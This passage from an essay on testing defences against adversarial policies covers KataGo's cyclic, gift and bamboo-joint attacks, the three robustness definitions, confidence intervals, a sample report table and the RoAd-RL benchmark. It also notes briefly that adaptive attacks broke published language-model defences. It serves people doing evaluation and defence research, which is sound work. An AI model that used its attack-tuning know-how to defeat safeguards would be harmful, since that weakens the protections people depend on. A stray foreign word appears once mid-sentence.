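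Researchers also cannot save computation by testing on small boards. Against victims with 512 visits, the attacks used by the gift adversary and the last adversary from the nine-round contest worked only on boards of 11×11 or larger, and the attack that exploits bamboo joints needed at least 15×15. The adversaries also won on 7×7 and 8×8 boards, but by playing ordinary Go as Black, probably because the compensation points favoured Black. Tseng and colleagues recommend boards of at least 13×13.

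To support a claim about a training method, researchers need victims from several random seeds. This is an inference from humanoid Sumo, where three wrestlers trained in the same way differed greatly in how often they lost. Checkpoints from one training run share most of their history, so they cannot replace separate seeds, but researchers can use them to test whether more of the same training removes a weakness. Wang and colleagues found that an adversary that beat Latest also did well against a checkpoint from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, but not against a much earlier one. An adversary trained against the earliest of these checkpoints did badly against the later two. Tseng and colleagues found that the cyclic weakness in their transformer appeared early in training and showed no sign of shrinking as the program got stronger.

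To support a claim about a defence, a study needs to test the hardened victim with both the old attack and a new one trained against it. It also needs an undefended control that otherwise resembles the hardened victim. Carlini and colleagues recommend the control because an attack that fails on both victims may itself be broken. They also warn against testing a defence only with the attack used to train it.

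The control is often the hardest part to get right. To check whether their new adversary exploited a weakness specific to transformers, Tseng and colleagues trained a small convolutional network with the same self-play settings and found that it was also highly vulnerable. KataGo's main training run has no such matched control. The nearest control for the May 2023 network is the December 2022 network, but the later one had about 2,800 more GPU-days of training, nearly all of it ordinary self-play. A stricter control would be a copy of the December network trained for the same extra time without attack positions.

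### Three definitions of robustness

"Robust" can mean several things even when researchers agree on the victim, and robustness under each of the three definitions from Tseng and colleagues needs to be measured separately.

An agent is **human-robust** if a person of ordinary skill could not rescue it from its mistakes. In the definition, an all-knowing observer picks the moments at which the person takes over. The agent fails if the person, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result, which in Go means turning a loss into a win. The improvement must be intentional because a person could also foil an attack by accident. For example, some beginners waste moves by rushing to capture stones that are already lost, and this habit could happen to stop an attack.

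To assess whether a human amateur would avoid the agent's decisive mistakes, someone who understands the game looks for those mistakes in the agent's losses. Tseng and colleagues judge that an amateur would almost always avoid the mistakes behind all their attacks. Their expert judgement is convincing, but a stricter test would show the critical positions to amateurs and count how many find the right move.

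**Training-compute robustness** at level p is the least computation needed to produce an adversary that wins at least a fraction 1 − p of its games while using no more computation per move than the victim. Experiments can give only an upper limit, because nobody can try every way of training an adversary. At the 50% level, the computation used to train the victim is an upper limit even if no attack has been tried, because a copy of the victim would win half the games. An attacker who has the weights can make that copy without any training, so robustness against white-box attackers at this level is zero.

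For example, the adversary that exploits bamboo joints won 81% of games against the final nine-round victim at 512 visits, using 5% as much computation as it took to train the victim. The victim's robustness at the 19% level is therefore at most 5% of its training computation. The adversary used 600 visits per move, slightly more than the victim, but about half of them ran only its own much smaller network. Tseng and colleagues also checked whether their weaker adversaries were winning just by searching more. With only 64 visits, three of them still won 55% to 91% of games against victims with 512.

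**Inference-compute robustness** is the rate at which the victim's results improve as it searches more before each move. Researchers play the same adversary against the victim at increasing numbers of search visits, then compare the victim's improvement with its improvement against a copy of itself whose number of visits stays fixed.

By this measure, the hardened Go programs did fairly well against the gift and bamboo-joint adversaries but badly against the strongest cyclic ones. The overall score is the slowest improvement against any adversary, so new attacks can only make it worse. The definitions can also conflict. The gift attack took little computation to find and exposes a blunder no amateur would make, yet more search mostly defeats it. A report that calls KataGo "robust" or "not robust" to this attack needs to specify the definition.

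### How many games, and how many victims

When an adversary wins no games at all, its true win rate may still be above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of losing n games in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval, which both Go teams use, leaves a 2.5% chance of error at each end. After no wins in n games, its upper limit is the value of p that makes (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.025:

upper limit = 1 − 0.025^(1/n)

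After 50 games without a loss, the upper limit on the victim's loss rate is 7.1%. The hardened KataGo network that won all 50 of its games against the cyclic adversary might therefore still lose as many as one game in fourteen. The limit falls to 1.8% after 200 games without a loss and to 0.9% after 400. Ruling out a loss rate of 1% takes 368 games without a loss.

These limits account for luck in games against one particular adversary. They don't cover the chance that another adversary would do better, however many games are played against the first. Random testing can similarly miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion trials. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of catching the failure, but an attacker who searches for it may find it quickly.

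Testing only a few victims gives little evidence about a training method. If an attack beats all three victims trained from different random seeds, the exact binomial 95% interval for the share of such victims it would beat runs from 29% to 100%. If it beats ten out of ten, the lower limit rises to 69%. Playing 1,000 games against each of the three victims would measure their individual weaknesses very precisely but would not narrow this interval.

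### A sample report

The table is a report on the KataGo network of May 2023. Each item is listed with the source of the advice to include it. One GPU-day is one day of computing on a V100 graphics processor, and the ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

| Item | Entry for this victim | Source of the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Exact checkpoint | kata1-b60c320-s7701878528-d3323518127, frozen | Carlini and colleagues |
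| Training history | Self-play; for the last five months, some games (0.08% at first) started from cyclic-attack positions | Inference from the confusion between KataGo versions |
| Search and rules | 4,096 and 100,000 visits in the re-attack; Tromp-Taylor rules; 19×19 board | Inference from the dispute over the passing attack |
| Normal strength | Needed: games against the December 2022 network at equal visits | Carlini and colleagues |
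| Undefended control | December 2022 network lost 50 of 50 games to the old attack at 200 visits (93–100%) | Carlini and colleagues |
| Old attack | 0 wins in 50 games at 32 visits (0–7.1%); 0 in 400 at 1,600 visits (0–0.9%) | Carlini and colleagues |
| Re-attack | 188 wins in 400 games at 4,096 visits (42–52%); 7 in 40 at 100,000 visits (7–33%) | Carlini and colleagues |
| Attacker's access | Gray-box | Carlini and colleagues |
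| Attacker's tuning | Original cyclic adversary trained further, first against an earlier hardened network; victim's search raised to 2,048 visits; adversary's search 600 visits | Carlini and colleagues |
| Attacker's computation | 1,155 GPU-days of new training; 3,378 in total, or 13% of the victim's | Tseng and colleagues |
| Supported claim | Hardening stopped the old attack, but the retrained adversary still wins many games by capturing rings | Inference |

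The interval for 188 wins in 400 games includes 50%, so the claim needs evidence of how KataGo lost, not just the win rate. The interval for the 17.5% win rate at 100,000 visits is too wide to support strong conclusions.

The entry for normal strength needs a number so that readers can tell how much skill the victim lost in gaining protection. Tseng and colleagues report that, at 4,096 visits, the final victim of the nine-round contest was 107 points weaker than Latest on the Elo rating scale used for chess and Go.

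A report that compares several victims must also show that they faced equally serious attacks. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) reports that mismatched models, unverified code and uneven computing budgets bias many tests of attacks on machine learning models. For learned attackers, an equal budget means tuning the attack with equal effort for each victim, because the best settings for one victim often fail on another.

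### General guidance on adaptive attacks

In computer security, an adaptive attack is an attack adjusted to the defence it faces. A re-attack on a hardened victim is an adaptive attack that the attacker adjusts through training. Carlini and colleagues consider adaptive attacks the most important part of any paper that proposes a defence, and see very little value in tests without them. They want designers to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, and to try as hard as possible to break it themselves.

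Defences often fail even when their designers have attempted adaptive attacks against them. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* describes 13 such cases. The же pattern has since appeared with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 defences, most of which had originally seemed almost impossible to attack.

Most of the 2019 advice applies to game-playing agents, but some of it needs adjusting. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking that an attack has converged, for instance by verifying that doubling the number of steps would not make it more successful. This check matters when an attack fails, because the failure of an adversary that is still improving is not evidence that the victim is robust. Even an adversary that has stopped improving may be stuck, as several were in the nine-round contest. The adversary with the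 larger ring was still improving when Tseng and colleagues stopped training it, but it had already won 75% of its games, which was enough to show that the victim was vulnerable.

Image researchers have partly solved the problem of weak testing with a standard set of attacks called AutoAttack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety. Fixed settings make results comparable and leave researchers less room to choose a weak attack, but they suit learned adversaries poorly. A standard test for game-playing agents would probably have to fix the range of settings to search and the amount of computation, but let the best settings vary between victims.

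Carlini and colleagues also insist that an attack breaks a defence only if it stays within the threat model set by the defence's designers. Attacks outside it, like the bystander attacks on PATROL, are useful research but don't count as breaking the defence. This rule is fair only if the designers state their threat model precisely. If they claim only that a victim is "robust to adversarial policies", an attack may use any legal opponent.

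The authors warn against treating their checklist as a test to pass. Some of the strongest defences of the time did not meet every item, and a useless defence could meet them all.

### What RoAd-RL records about its agents

*RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026), a benchmark for attacks on observations, shows the progress made in choosing and reporting victims. Mohan, Kriegl and Schön trained six agents to land a simulated spacecraft or drive on a motorway. They combined the agents with different attacks and defences in 192 configurations and ran 600 episodes of each. For every agent, they report the task, the learning algorithm, the number of training episodes and the best average reward over 200 episodes. They also say they used the default training settings of a public software library.

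Reporting a victim's training reward can prevent a serious misreading. The spacecraft agent trained with PPO seemed to do better under attack than without it, scoring between 1.28 and 1.47 on a scale where 1 means no change. But its best training reward was only 122.5, while an agent trained with DQN on the same task reached 273.4. Mohan and colleagues conclude that the PPO agent was not robust, because it was so weak that small disturbances sometimes helped it by accident.

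The motorway agent trained with PPO, on a task that Mohan and colleagues count as largely robust, scored exactly 1.000 under every attack and with every defence. An agent that takes the same action whatever it observes would produce the same scores. One way to check for this, suggested by Carlini and colleagues, is to increase the size of the changes to the observations until the victim fails. If it never fails, it probably isn't using its observations.

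Another of their checks is whether an attack that refines its changes over several steps does more damage than a single-step attack, as it should. The single-step attack hurt the DQN spacecraft agent more, lowering its score to 0.793, compared with 0.848 for the multi-step attack. This would suggest a fault in the multi-step attack if the victim were an image classifier, but it might not in reinforcement learning. Both attacks try to disturb the agent's choice at each moment, and the choice that looks worst at one moment may not lead to the worst landing.

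RoAd-RL falls short of the sample report mainly in its choice of victims. It uses only one trained agent for each combination of task and algorithm, and its three random seeds vary the test episodes. Its scores therefore describe six agents and provide little evidence about DQN or PPO in general. None of the six was adversarially trained, which Mohan and colleagues leave to future work.

The defences tested are filters that clean up observations before the agent receives them. In the benchmark, the attack has access to the agent but not to the filter, so it can't adapt to the defence. The positive results for filters are therefore provisional, and less secure than the negative ones. One filter, meant to detect attacks, cut a motorway agent's score from about 1 to 0.15 when the attack itself had done no harm.

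### The cost of re-attacking

A researcher with a promising defence may reasonably object that this testing takes too much computation. In the nine-round Go contest, the attacks took 18 times as much as the defence. In the fourth round, the defence took 8 GPU-days and the attack that followed took 1,195. If every defence needed that much testing, only a few well-funded laboratories could publish one.

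The ratio overstates the compute needed for a single test, because it covers nine attacks, most of which served to train the next victim. Testing the finished victim takes only one good re-attack. The adversary that stalls by passing needed 211 GPU-days of new training, less than the defence, because it started from the existing cyclic adversary. It showed that the victim was vulnerable at 512 visits, but only the ninth adversary, with far more training, revealed the weakness at 4,096 visits. A re-attack that uses little compute can therefore be enough to refute a defence, but if it fails, that is weak evidence that the defence is robust.

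Tseng and colleagues also suspect that they could have saved 420 GPU-days in the fourth round by starting the adversary against the finished victim with very little search, as they did in later rounds.

Outside Go, thorough tests can require fairly little computation. The large set of attackers in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* took about 1,400 processor-hours per agent on each robot, or about a day on a 64-core machine.

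The experiments suggest an order of testing that would save compute, though no source sets it out. Testers would first replay the old attack, since a defence that fails this test needs no further testing. Next, they would train the old adversary further against the hardened victim, beginning with little search, and stop once it wins clearly at the settings that matter. They would train a new adversary, from scratch or from an early checkpoint, only if the victim survives. Most failed defences would then take little compute to reject, and testers would need large amounts only for defences that might work.

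Leaving the re-attack to other researchers is risky because they may not do it. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) notes that outside researchers broke more than 50 published defences in earlier work on adversarial attacks, but predicts that this will happen less with language models because many researchers will lack the resources or the incentive. The same problem applies to Go programs. Researchers who lack the resources for a re-attack can still publish the frozen weights and claim only that the victim resists the old attack.
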